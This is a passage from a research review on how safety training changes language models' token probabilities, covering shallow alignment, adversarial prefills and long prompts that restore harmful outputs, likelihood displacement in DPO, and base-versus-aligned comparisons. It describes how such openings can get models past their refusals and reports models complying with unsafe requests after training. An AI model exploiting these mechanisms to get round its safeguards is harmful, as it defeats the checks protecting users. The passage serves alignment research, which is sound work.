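Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and that a certain opening is 1,000 times more likely in a harmful answer than in a harmless one. The odds that an answer is harmful are 1 to 99 overall and 1,000 to 99 among answers with that opening, so about 91% of those answers are harmful.

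| Harmful answers without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|
| 40% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

Training that lowers the rate from 40% to 1% appears to have achieved almost nothing once somebody supplies the opening, though it looks successful without it. Training that lowers the rate to 0.001% remains effective against the same opening. This difference depends on how far the rate falls and is unrelated to where the lost probability goes.

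The table also shows why rates of harmful output are a poor measure of persistence. In log-odds, the opening adds the same amount, ln 1,000 or 6.9, in every row. The gap between the 40% model and the 1% model is 4.2 both with and without the opening, so the change has persisted by the difference in differences, even though most answers with the opening are harmful. In the cancellation argument, the gap instead closes because nothing distinguishes the two models after the opening. These two cases could easily look alike in a count of harmful answers, but they would differ in log-odds.

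Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part, with a small share α, and a well-behaved part. Each further sentence of a suitable prompt is better evidence for the ill-behaved part, and on average it adds at least a fixed amount d to the log-odds. However small α is, a long enough prompt makes the whole model act like its ill-behaved part. The length that is guaranteed to be enough, in sentences, is

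(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / d

where ε is how close the behaviour has to come. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated d at between 5 and 20 for the Llama models, which puts the extra length at roughly a third of a sentence to a sentence and a half.

Nobody can extract an ill-behaved part from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues based these estimates on a substitute, a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to show the negative side of traits such as agreeableness. As prompts consistent with that behaviour grew longer, the original chat model's probabilities approached those of the copy. On the fitted curve, the turning point came at about three sentences, close to the length at which the behaviour actually changed. In the pretrained model, d was about five times smaller than in the chat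 model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The theorem supports the suppression account by explaining how rare behaviour can come back. But it requires only that α is above zero, which is equally true after displacement, so it can't distinguish between the two accounts. It also assumes that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved under every prompt and that each new sentence keeps adding evidence. Training that made the ill-behaved part milder, so that it sometimes broke off, would violate the first assumption.

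### Why later words may get no training signal

The formula describes the result training would produce if it worked perfectly. Two papers from 2026 examine the training process itself, and both conclude that the later words of an answer receive little training signal.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers an objective that combines a harm score for the complete answer with a KL penalty. The expected harm at each position is the average score over all the ways the model might finish the answer, and choosing a token usually raises or lowers it. Young proves that the gradient at a position, meaning the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights there, equals the covariance between the expected harm after each token and the change in weights that would make that token more likely.

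The gradient of expected harm with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability times the difference between its expected harm and the average. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5, and one leads to expected harm of 0.9 and the other to 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the gradients are +0.2 and −0.2, so training lowers the first token's logit and raises the second's. If both tokens lead to expected harm of 0.9, both gradients are zero, so training favors neither token even though the expected harm is high.

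Young defines the harm horizon as the point after which the remaining tokens no longer affect the harm score. Beyond it, the harm gradient is exactly zero. Where the score is nearly settled, the gradient is small, at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm that the token at that position still explains. If the harm penalty is weak, the KL divergence from the base model at each position should shrink with that variance. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens.

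Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. But the theorem applies only where the opening tokens settle the harm score, the same condition that made the factors cancel above. An answer that starts badly and then recovers would violate this condition if the score reflected the recovery. Young recognises that in practice the score comes from a reward model, which may have a harm horizon of its own as an artefact of its training. The theorem would then be relevant to real models even where later tokens could still change the true harm.

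The analysis also assumes that training can adjust each position separately. In real models, all positions share the same weights, so a change aimed at the first word also affects the fiftieth. Young analyzes this case in an appendix and finds that later positions can differ from the base model, but that the differences are uncorrelated with harm. Young therefore predicts that an aligned model deep into a harmful answer will have somewhat different probabilities from the base model but about the same probability of switching to a refusal. If so, a KL difference late in an answer is not evidence of deep alignment.

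The paper proposes this as a test but does not run it. The prediction is also less certain than the theorem. The late differences are uncorrelated with harm because, by definition, nothing after the horizon can affect the harm score. But since the model uses the same weights throughout an answer, training it to refuse at the start could still make it more likely to refuse in the middle, which safety researchers would want.

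Young's proposed remedy adds a penalty whenever the model fails to produce a recovery word, such as the start of an apology, after a harmful passage. Beyond the horizon, the optimum again has an exact form, in which the log-odds of the recovery words rise by a fixed amount and the relative odds of all other words stay the same. With a shift of 4.6, recovery words that had a probability of 1% in the base model rise to 50%. Harmful and benign mass fall by the same factor, so the log-odds between them do not change, and a paired comparison would show neither suppression nor displacement of harmful words in particular. A researcher who measured only ln(h/b) would see no effect in a model that now refuses half the time, which is another reason to report refusal mass separately.

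Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for supervised fine-tuning and DPO through a different argument. Language models tend to continue a text in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its strict form, for any ε > 0, however small, there is a position in a training answer after which the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε.

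Supervised fine-tuning has little effect on a token the model is already nearly certain of, because the gradient on the correct token's logit has a size of one minus the token's probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the gradient's size is 0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, for both methods, the gradients on late tokens stay small over a fixed number of training steps and the probabilities of those tokens stay close to the base model's. The proof requires small enough steps and limits on how sharply the model's outputs change with its weights.

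Lyu and colleagues checked the main assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the average probability of the next token in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off without approaching one. They argue that probabilities around 0.5 are high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, and present the result as support for a softer version of the assumption.

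The softer version supports much less of the theorem. At a probability of 0.5, the push on the correct token is still 0.5, about half of what it was for the first word, and the paper's bound is too loose to rule out substantial changes. An average of 0.5 could also come from a mix of near-certain tokens and uncertain ones, in which case training would still affect the uncertain ones. The measurements make it plausible that later words receive a weaker signal, but don't show that it vanishes.

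The two explanations point to different remedies. If Young is right, the score has to reward recovery. If Lyu and colleagues are right, training on texts where the base model is confident in a harmful continuation should be enough, because a refusal there has a low probability and training raises it strongly. They tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat to return to a refusal after harmful text in the middle of an answer. The rate of harmful answers after such text was between 77% and 86% with ordinary refusal training and between 3% and 6% with the new training. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess a conversation before it commits to a decision, likewise found a divergence that was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. The explanations therefore predict shallow alignment for certain objectives and datasets, both of which developers can change.

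### Likelihood displacement

DPO starts from the same formula for the best model. Solved for the reward, the formula gives R = β ln(p/p₀) + β ln Z, and since Z depends only on the prompt, it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. This allows training to use the model's own probabilities in place of a reward model. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, DPO minimises

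−ln σ( β × [ ln(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − ln(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the difference in square brackets grows, and it depends on nothing else.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.10. One trained model gives them 0.20 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.005. The preferred answer is ten times as likely as the dispreferred one in both trained models, so the loss is the same. But in the second model both answers have become less likely, and 0.145 of the probability has moved to answers that were not in the training data. This shift is called likelihood displacement, and the objective doesn't determine where the probability goes.

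Razin and colleagues use the geometry of the model's embeddings to explain where the displaced probability goes. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden embedding of the text so far and the token's own vector, which is its row in the matrix that produces the logits. Training on a single pair of one-word answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

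An invented example with one relevant dimension, from denial to agreement, shows how this can go wrong. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training with "No" as the preferred word and "Never" as the rejected one moves the hidden embedding by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement. The logit of "Never" then falls by 2, the logit of "No" falls by 1, and the logit of "Yes" rises by 1.

| | No | Never | Yes |
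|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

Training has raised the probability of "No" from 8 times that of "Never" to about 22 times, so it has succeeded by its own measure. But "No" has lost more than a third of its probability, and everything that "No" and "Never" lost has gone to "Yes". Subtracting one answer's token vector from the other's cancels what they have in common, and when the answers are similar in meaning, the remainder can point in almost any direction. In a real model the token vectors also change, which tends to raise the preferred token's probability, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

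Real models behaved much like this. Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask the model to say in one word whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words and then ran DPO on a single prompt, repeating the experiment with ten different prompts for each pair of words. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

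Some of the drops in probability were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but that probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or a space in front. A researcher who added up the probabilities of all the written forms of the word would see no loss. Razin and colleagues call such shifts benign, and shifts to words with a different or opposite meaning catastrophic.

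For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the way matter as well. The theory yields a measure of how similar two answers look to the model, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred answer and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|²

The first term is large when the two sums point the same way, and the second subtracts the squared length of H⁺, the preferred answer's sum. If H⁺ is (3, 0), the score is 15 − 9 = 6 when H⁻ is (5, 1) and 3 − 9 = −6 when H⁻ is (1, 3). A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

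The derivation assumes that training can set each hidden embedding freely. This is a considerable simplification, so the test on real data matters. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained three models on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, without exception in the results for UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets. Training on low-scoring groups made the preferred answers more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits between the texts and one on their last hidden embeddings, did not predict the losses. CHES tends to be higher when the dispreferred answer is longer, and for the safety experiment the researchers used a version that corrects for length.

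In the experiment most relevant to harmful words, Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, a judge model labelled them, and DPO trained the model to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the model was often trained to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". After training, the models complied with requests they had previously refused. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on prompts not used in training.

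Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which directly rewards the preferred answer's probability, also prevented the fall but raised the refusal rate less. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores. Training on pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers was harmful.

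This is evidence that safety training can move probability out of refusals and into harmful answers, the opposite of what displacement predicts. It counts against the idea that probability taken from a bad answer naturally moves to a good one, but gives only limited support to suppression. Compliance may have returned because an earlier preference for it persisted, or because of how the embeddings happened to be arranged, and the experiment did not compare the result with the base models. Razin and colleagues regard where the lost probability goes as an open problem outside simple settings like these.

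### Squeezing and later fixes

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several rival explanations for likelihood displacement, including the earlier fine-tuning stage, limited model capacity and an effect called squeezing. Squeezing complicates the simple account of suppression, in which training lowers a harmful word's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged.

Even in the simplest case, a gradient descent step that lowers one word's log-probability also raises the logit of every other word, in proportion to that other word's probability. Suppose "help", "fly" and "control" have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training takes one exaggerated step against "control". Its logit falls by 0.9, while those of "help" and "fly" rise by 0.6 and 0.3. The new probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. Although the step targeted only "control", the ratio of "help" to "fly"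 has risen from 2.0 to 2.7.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when a training step penalises one output, the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability, and that this effect is stronger when the penalised output is rarer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in plain logistic regression, so it comes from the softmax and does not require a large neural network. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole answers in reinforcement learning.

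In a paired comparison, squeezing would raise b/r if the leading word was benign, and the result would resemble both displacement and general sharpening. Squeezing could also work against safety. If the most likely answer to a request is harmful and training penalises a different, rarer harmful answer, much of the probability that the rarer answer loses should go to the most likely one. This might happen if the training data covers only unusual kinds of harm and the model has not yet learned to refuse.

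Pipano and colleagues trace part of the problem to the derivation of DPO. The original objective penalises divergence from the reference over all possible answers. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, which applies the penalty only to answers in the training data. Under this objective, the best model gives every answer in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. A typical dataset has only two answers per prompt, so such an answer almost certainly exists. A low DPO loss therefore does not guarantee that a model is near the optimum for the original objective, and the cancellation argument may not apply to that model.

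Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with a measure that does not have this defect. In their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to summarise Reddit posts, it reduced the loss of probability and performed about as well as DPO. The evaluation covered summaries and general chat but not refusals.

Other fixes directly keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined DPO with a supervised term and found that the fall largely disappeared, though it did not test whether the probability would have fallen without the term. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared several methods on UltraFeedback and found that training on only the half of the data selected by CHES gave better results than adding a supervised term or using Cal-DPO, which adjusts the loss to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling. DPO may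 therefore have changed two models' probabilities in quite different ways, depending on which of these fixes the developers used and how similar the paired answers were.

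## Comparisons across the whole vocabulary

Several groups have compared a base model with its aligned version over every token in the vocabulary, which removes the need for word lists. Their results are fairly consistent on how much alignment changes token probabilities and at which positions in an answer. They show less about which words gained the probability that other words lost.

### How often the first choice changes

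*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, published by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues in 2023, introduced a method that several later studies borrowed. The aligned model first answers a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers give the base model the same question and partial answer, and record how highly it ranks the aligned model's token, which they call the base rank. They call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more.

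Lin and colleagues compared chat models with their base models on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the answers, 77.7% of its tokens were also the base model's first choice and 14.5% were its second or third. The remaining 7.8%, which the base model ranked lower, counted as shifted. Across three pairs of 7B models (Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, each with its base model), they put the shifted share at 5% to 7%. Words that carried facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were mostly unshifted. Many of the shifted tokens were typical of a polite assistant, such as "Thank", "Here" and "Remember". Others were typical of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and "However".

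They took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their list also fits the idea that refusals gain much of the probability that safety training moves. But the base rank measures only the token the aligned model chose, so it can miss large changes in the probabilities of other tokens. Suppose a base model gives "help", "fly" and "control" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the aligned model gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. "Control" has become 25 times less likely, yet the position counts as unshifted because "help" ranks first in both models.

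The measure can also exaggerate small changes. In that base model, raising the logit of "fly" by 0.14 would put it ahead of "help". If "help" had started with a probability of 0.90 and "fly" with 0.05, it would take a rise of 2.9. As expected, *Nudging* (2024) found that in pairs such as OLMo-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the two models' first choices differed more often when the base model was less certain. The share of unshifted positions therefore partly measures how predictable the text is.

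A model's behaviour can change substantially even when its probabilities change at only a few positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning. One of them, SimpleRL, had almost the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. As the base model solved competition problems, the team replaced fewer than 4% of its tokens with SimpleRL's choices. Accuracy rose from about 8% to 25%, matching SimpleRL's own. Replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's choices brought accuracy back down to 8%. The experiment tested mathematics rather than safety, but a refusal also depends on a few early words, which can decide the whole answer.

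### Divergence by position

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary instead of one token:

KL(aligned, base) = sum over all tokens of p_aligned × ln(p_aligned / p_base)

Lin and colleagues averaged the base rank of the aligned model's tokens at each position and found that it fell as the answer went on. The average was below five from around the fifth position. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise shows that the disagreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version falls with position and then stays low.

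These results are a weak test of safety training because they come from text that an aligned model wrote itself, where harmful words are rarely plausible. Once the aligned model has begun a refusal, the base model will usually continue it, so the two models' word probabilities would be similar late in the answer even if they assigned completely different probabilities to harmful text.

The June 2024 measurement by Qi and colleagues used harmful text instead. They took 330 harmful instructions from HEx-PHI, a test set covering 11 kinds of misuse, and a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers. Neither the base nor the aligned version of Llama-2-7B or Gemma-7B had an advantage in predicting the answers, because a different model wrote them. After the first few tokens, each answer is also an adversarial frame, so the later positions are relevant to persistence.

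The term shallow alignment comes from this experiment. Qi and colleagues describe most of the KL divergence as falling on the first few tokens, where it is just enough to produce a basic refusal. The objectives and data described earlier partly explain why later positions change little.

The pattern is not universal. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, repeated the measurement on a safety dataset and a general one. The divergence stayed high throughout the answers on the safety data but was very low on the general data. The low divergence on general data is a useful control, because training that changed the model's style everywhere would have raised divergence on both datasets.

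*ShallowDefend* used a different control, a second model fine-tuned without the safety alignment, and the spread-out divergence described earlier was between this model and the aligned one. Both diverged sharply from the base model at the first position and stayed different from it throughout, because both had learned to assess a conversation before answering. A researcher with only the base model for comparison would have attributed this change of format to safety training. The same misattribution could easily occur with the ordinary chat models in the other studies, since their developers taught them to follow instructions and to refuse in overlapping stages.

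### Base-favoured tokens

Thong Bach and colleagues looked for the individual words that changed, which an average divergence does not identify. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* defines a base-favoured token as one with a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned model. They counted these tokens in harmful HEx-PHI requests with an opening meant to get past a refusal, and in ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public dataset.

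| Position in the answer | Harmful requests | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| Sixteenth token onwards | 35 | 25 |

Most of the frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, and few were explicitly harmful. If this reflects safety training, it counts against pure suppression, under which only harmful words can be base-favoured. In the first example in this report, lowering the logit of "control" makes it the only base-favoured token, whereas raising the logit of "help" makes both "fly" and "control" base-favoured.

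A list full of punctuation can have other causes, though. When a model becomes more certain of its first choice, nearly all the other tokens lose probability, and punctuation marks are common enough to appear often among them. Supervised fine-tuning is another possible cause. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the base-rank method to models trained for mathematics and reasoning, not safety, and found that supervised fine-tuning shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning did, many of them related to formatting.

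The definition of base-favoured tokens hardly supports Bach and colleagues' reading of them as signs of incomplete training. If training had not affected a token, its probability would be the same in both models and it would not be base-favoured. A high count of these tokens late in a harmful answer shows that training changed the probabilities there, which is closer to the opposite of their reading.

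The paper is also inconsistent about how it selects the tokens. The definition compares probabilities, but the algorithm takes the k tokens with the largest difference in logits (k is 100 in the training experiments). Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits would change those differences without changing any probability. The reported counts, which vary between 25 and 45, must also come from some other procedure, perhaps a comparison restricted to the most likely tokens, because the algorithm always returns k tokens.

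The mismatch between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3, noted earlier, affects the counting experiment. It may be only a slip in the description, because the appendix and the test of prefilled openings both name Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the aligned model. If the description is accurate, each comparison mixes two differences:

ln(3.1 base / 3 Instruct) = ln(3.1 base / 3 base) + ln(3 base / 3 Instruct)

Here each name stands for the probability that model gives the token. Only the second term is due to alignment. Suppose a bullet point has probability 0.06 in the 3.1 base model, 0.04 in the 3 base model and 0.05 in the 3 Instruct model. It is base-favoured in the mismatched pair (3.1 base and 3 Instruct), although alignment raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.05.

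The mismatch between versions probably doesn't undermine the finding about punctuation, because an analysis of four matched pairs in the appendix also found many formatting tokens. It is more likely to have affected the counts by position. The gap between 45 and 30 is more trustworthy than either number only if the two versions differ equally on harmful and ordinary text. The two sets of text also differ in topic and in whether they have an adversarial opening, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

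To test whether base-favoured tokens matter, the researchers lowered their logits during generation in proportion to the gap between the base and aligned models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of short adversarial prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most general benchmarks. The penalty applied to harmful words as well as punctuation, so the result can't show that the formatting tokens were responsible. It does suggest that the difference between the two models contains a strong safety signal, since pushing the aligned model further in the direction of its training made it much safer.

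### Safety tokens

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked for the tokens that gained probability. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write safe answers to harmful questions from WildJailbreak, a public collection. At each position in these answers, they subtracted the base model's probability for each vocabulary token from the aligned model's. They averaged each token's differences over all positions and answers, and called the 50 tokens with the largest average gains "safety tokens". The top ten were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

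Several of these are parts of refusals, as expected in answers to harmful questions. The comma and "or" are harder to connect with safety. They may appear here because of the choice of text, since a model tends to give high probability to words it wrote itself. Any two models would show some gain of this kind for the common words of whichever model wrote the text. Repeating the calculation on harmless questions and subtracting the result would show which gains are specific to harmful questions.

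Absolute differences also give more weight to common words. A token that rises from 0.30 to 0.50 scores 0.20, while one that becomes a hundred times likelier, from 0.0001 to 0.01, scores only 0.0099. A harmful word that fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 would score just as low, even though the change in its log-odds would be very large.

Wang and colleagues then changed the logits of the 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded.

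| | Safety tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Raised | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Blocked | 41.5% | 34.0% |

The researchers infer that safe behaviour depends strongly on a small set of tokens. Raising the logits of these tokens had a large effect, but the random tokens are a weak control. The researchers added 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's weight by about 148. That can make a common word like "I" almost certain, while a typical token from a vocabulary of many thousands remains very unlikely. Equally common words would have been a better control. Blocking the safety tokens raised the success rate of harmful prompts by only eight percentage points, so most still failed. According to the paper, this intervention was on Qwen2.5-7B, its name for the base model. If so, the experiment provides evidence about how a base model avoids harmful answers, but only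 indirect evidence about what safety training added.

The differences in probability across the vocabulary add up to zero at every position, so the 50 largest gains are offset by losses on other tokens. A list of the tokens that lost the most probability would have been at least as relevant to deciding between displacement and suppression.

### How alignment concentrates probability

All these comparisons also reflect the general narrowing of a model's choices described earlier. Yang and colleagues measure this narrowing with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next words a model is choosing between. They compute the entropy at each position, which is the sum of −p × ln p over all tokens and is larger when the distribution is more spread out. They then average the entropy per token over the model's answers and take the exponential. If twelve words were equally likely at every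 position, the branching factor would be 12.

The same calculation gives a branching factor of 2.8 at a single position where "help", "fly" and "control" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the logit of "control", as in the first example, reduces this to 2.3, and raising the logit of "help" reduces it to 1.7. So a fall in the branching factor is compatible with both accounts.

Yang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, writing under constraints, news, stories and continuations of random characters. The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times as high as the aligned models', and at the start of an answer it could be 12 compared with 1.2. Alignment had a larger effect than model size, model generation or prompt complexity. Because none of these tasks was about safety, much of the narrowing in a chat model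 probably has little to do with harmful words.

The training stage that caused more of the narrowing differed between the two model sizes. On story-writing, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo-2 7B by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Differences between two finished chat models could therefore reflect their developers' training recipes as much as any safety measures.

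Narrowing can look like displacement, as a lower temperature can. It can also look like suppression if an unexpected opening reverses it. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped when the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, then fell as the model continued writing. In another test, models working through a plan had a higher branching factor after being told that an event had invalidated part of it than after being told that everything was going as expected. The difference was smaller in heavily aligned models.

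An adversarial prefill is also text that an aligned model would be unlikely to write. Suppose the base model gives "help", "fly" and "control" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both frames. In this example, the aligned model squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1 after a neutral opening, but leaves them unchanged after an unexpected one.

| | help | fly | control | help / fly |
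|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, either opening | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2 |
| Aligned model, neutral opening | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 | 4 |
| Aligned model, unexpected opening | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2 |

After the neutral opening, the pattern looks like displacement. After the unexpected opening, the model treats "control" like any other unlikely word, even though its old preferences seem to have returned. Testing a harmless but equally surprising opening would show the difference, because it would also undo the narrowing.

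A falling branching factor could also explain some of the decline in KL divergence with position that researchers attribute to shallow alignment. Yang and colleagues found that base models, too, become more certain as they write, which agrees with Lyu and colleagues' measurements on ready-made harmful answers. The same change in logits has a smaller effect on KL divergence when one word is already nearly certain. Suppose training raises one word's logit by 1. If that word and its only alternative each started at probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.11. If the word started at 0.01 and the alternative at 0.99, the divergence is 0.010, although the log-odds change by 1 in both cases. Some of the decline could therefore occur even if training had changed every position equally.

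In a further experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a word whenever the much larger base model Llama-3-70B was uncertain. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues suggest that alignment steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contained. This is close to the view behind the suppression account, but the branching factor is the same for a refusal, a recipe or a harmful answer if they are equally predictable.

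### Where the probability went

A KL divergence shows how far training moved the probabilities. The b/r test asks where they went, and splitting the divergence into parts shows what is missing from the total. Write h for the base model's harmful mass and h′ for the aligned model's. Then

KL(aligned, base) = A + (1 − h′) × B + h′ × C

A = h′ ln(h′/h) + (1 − h′) ln((1 − h′)/(1 − h))

A depends only on how much the total probability of the harmful words has changed. B is the KL divergence between the models over the words outside the harmful list, after rescaling those words' probabilities to sum to one in each model. C is the same quantity for the harmful words. B is zero under suppression, because the words outside the list keep their relative odds, and positive under displacement.

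In the earlier example, the base model had h = 0.40, b = 0.10 and r = 0.50, and training lowered harmful mass to 0.0625 under either account. If the words within each group keep their relative odds, A is 0.30 in both cases. Under suppression, A is the entire divergence, while displacement adds 0.23 through B, for a total of 0.53. The total alone can't show which account is correct, because a milder displacement that lowered h to 0.145 and raised b to 0.355 would also give a total of 0.30.

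Under the formula, if training only lowers the probabilities of all harmful words by the same factor, the divergence cannot exceed −ln(1 − h), the value it approaches as harmful mass goes to zero. Bach and colleagues report an average divergence of about 1.8 early in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to harmful requests. At a single position, suppression could produce 1.8 only if the base model gave harmful words at least 83% of its probability. A simpler explanation is that the aligned model is almost certain of a word, such as the start of a refusal, that the base model would choose about one time in six.

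The average fell to about 0.5 later in the answers. Although this is much smaller than 1.8, a divergence of 0.51 is enough to remove a harmful mass of 0.40 completely. It could equally come from changes in punctuation that leave harmful mass unchanged, and Young's prediction that late differences are unrelated to harm would make this explanation more likely. Only a divergence close to zero would settle whether harmful mass had changed, since all the probabilities would then be nearly the same as in the base model.

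Measuring B requires both models' probabilities at the same point in the same text, and most of these studies had them at some stage.

| Study | Text | Could its data give b/r? |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful answers from a third model | Yes, with word lists |
| Bach and colleagues | Harmful requests with adversarial openings; ordinary instructions | Yes, once the model versions match |
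| Lin and colleagues | The aligned model's own answers | Only where harmful words are mostly implausible |
| Wang and colleagues | The aligned model's own safe answers | Only in safe text |
| Yang and colleagues | Each model's own answers | No |

Yang and colleagues let each model write its own text, so the two models' probabilities were not measured at the same point in the same text. They also dropped the least likely words at each step, which held up to about 10% of the probability and would include many harmful words. *Sparse but Critical* used a similar cut-off in its main comparison, but it examined where probability moved. At the positions that changed most, more than 80% of the trained models' first choices were already among the base model's top three. A safety study could apply the same analysis to harmful answers if it kept the full distribution and reported refusals separately.

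Qi and colleagues' experiment is the best starting point, because it used matched pairs and text in which harmful words are likely. Reviewers would need to mark the harmful, benign and refusal words at a sample of positions in the 330 answers. Recalculating the probabilities would then give b/r for both models under an adversarial frame, without generating new harmful text. The experiment has no neutral frame, so a full test would also need harmless answers to similar questions.

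## Comparisons of chosen harmful and benign words

Whole-vocabulary comparisons show how far training moved a model's probabilities. To learn whether harmful words lost probability and benign words gained it, a researcher has to choose words of each kind and compare them directly. The studies below cover parts of the two-by-two design described earlier. One compares matched pairs of models without an adversarial frame. Another contrasts frames, but only in models that have not been aligned. The rest vary the framing or the form of the answer, mostly in aligned models alone.

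### Coin flips in matched pairs

Nguyen ran the coin-flip test on 13 matched pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 400 prompts stops before the user reports the result of a coin flip between a harmless and a harmful task. A model with no preference should assign the two outcomes equal probability.

To score a prompt, Nguyen divides the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" by their sum, then subtracts the harmful outcome's share from the harmless outcome's share. The bias is the average score over all prompts. It is zero for a model that always gives both outcomes equal probability and +1 for a model that is always certain of the harmless outcome.

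Balancing the prompts cancels out habits unrelated to harm. Suppose a model gives "heads" a 60% probability regardless of which task it leads to. The model scores +0.2 when heads leads to the harmless task and −0.2 when tails leads to it, so the average is zero. If the model also shifts ten percentage points of probability to the harmless outcome in each case, the scores become +0.4 and 0, and the average is +0.2.

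The base models stayed near zero at every size, except Qwen 2.5 72B, which mildly favoured the harmless task. Most of the aligned models favoured the harmless task, some strongly. Nguyen lists exact values for six.

| Aligned model | Bias | Average share of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.078 | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.257 | 63% |
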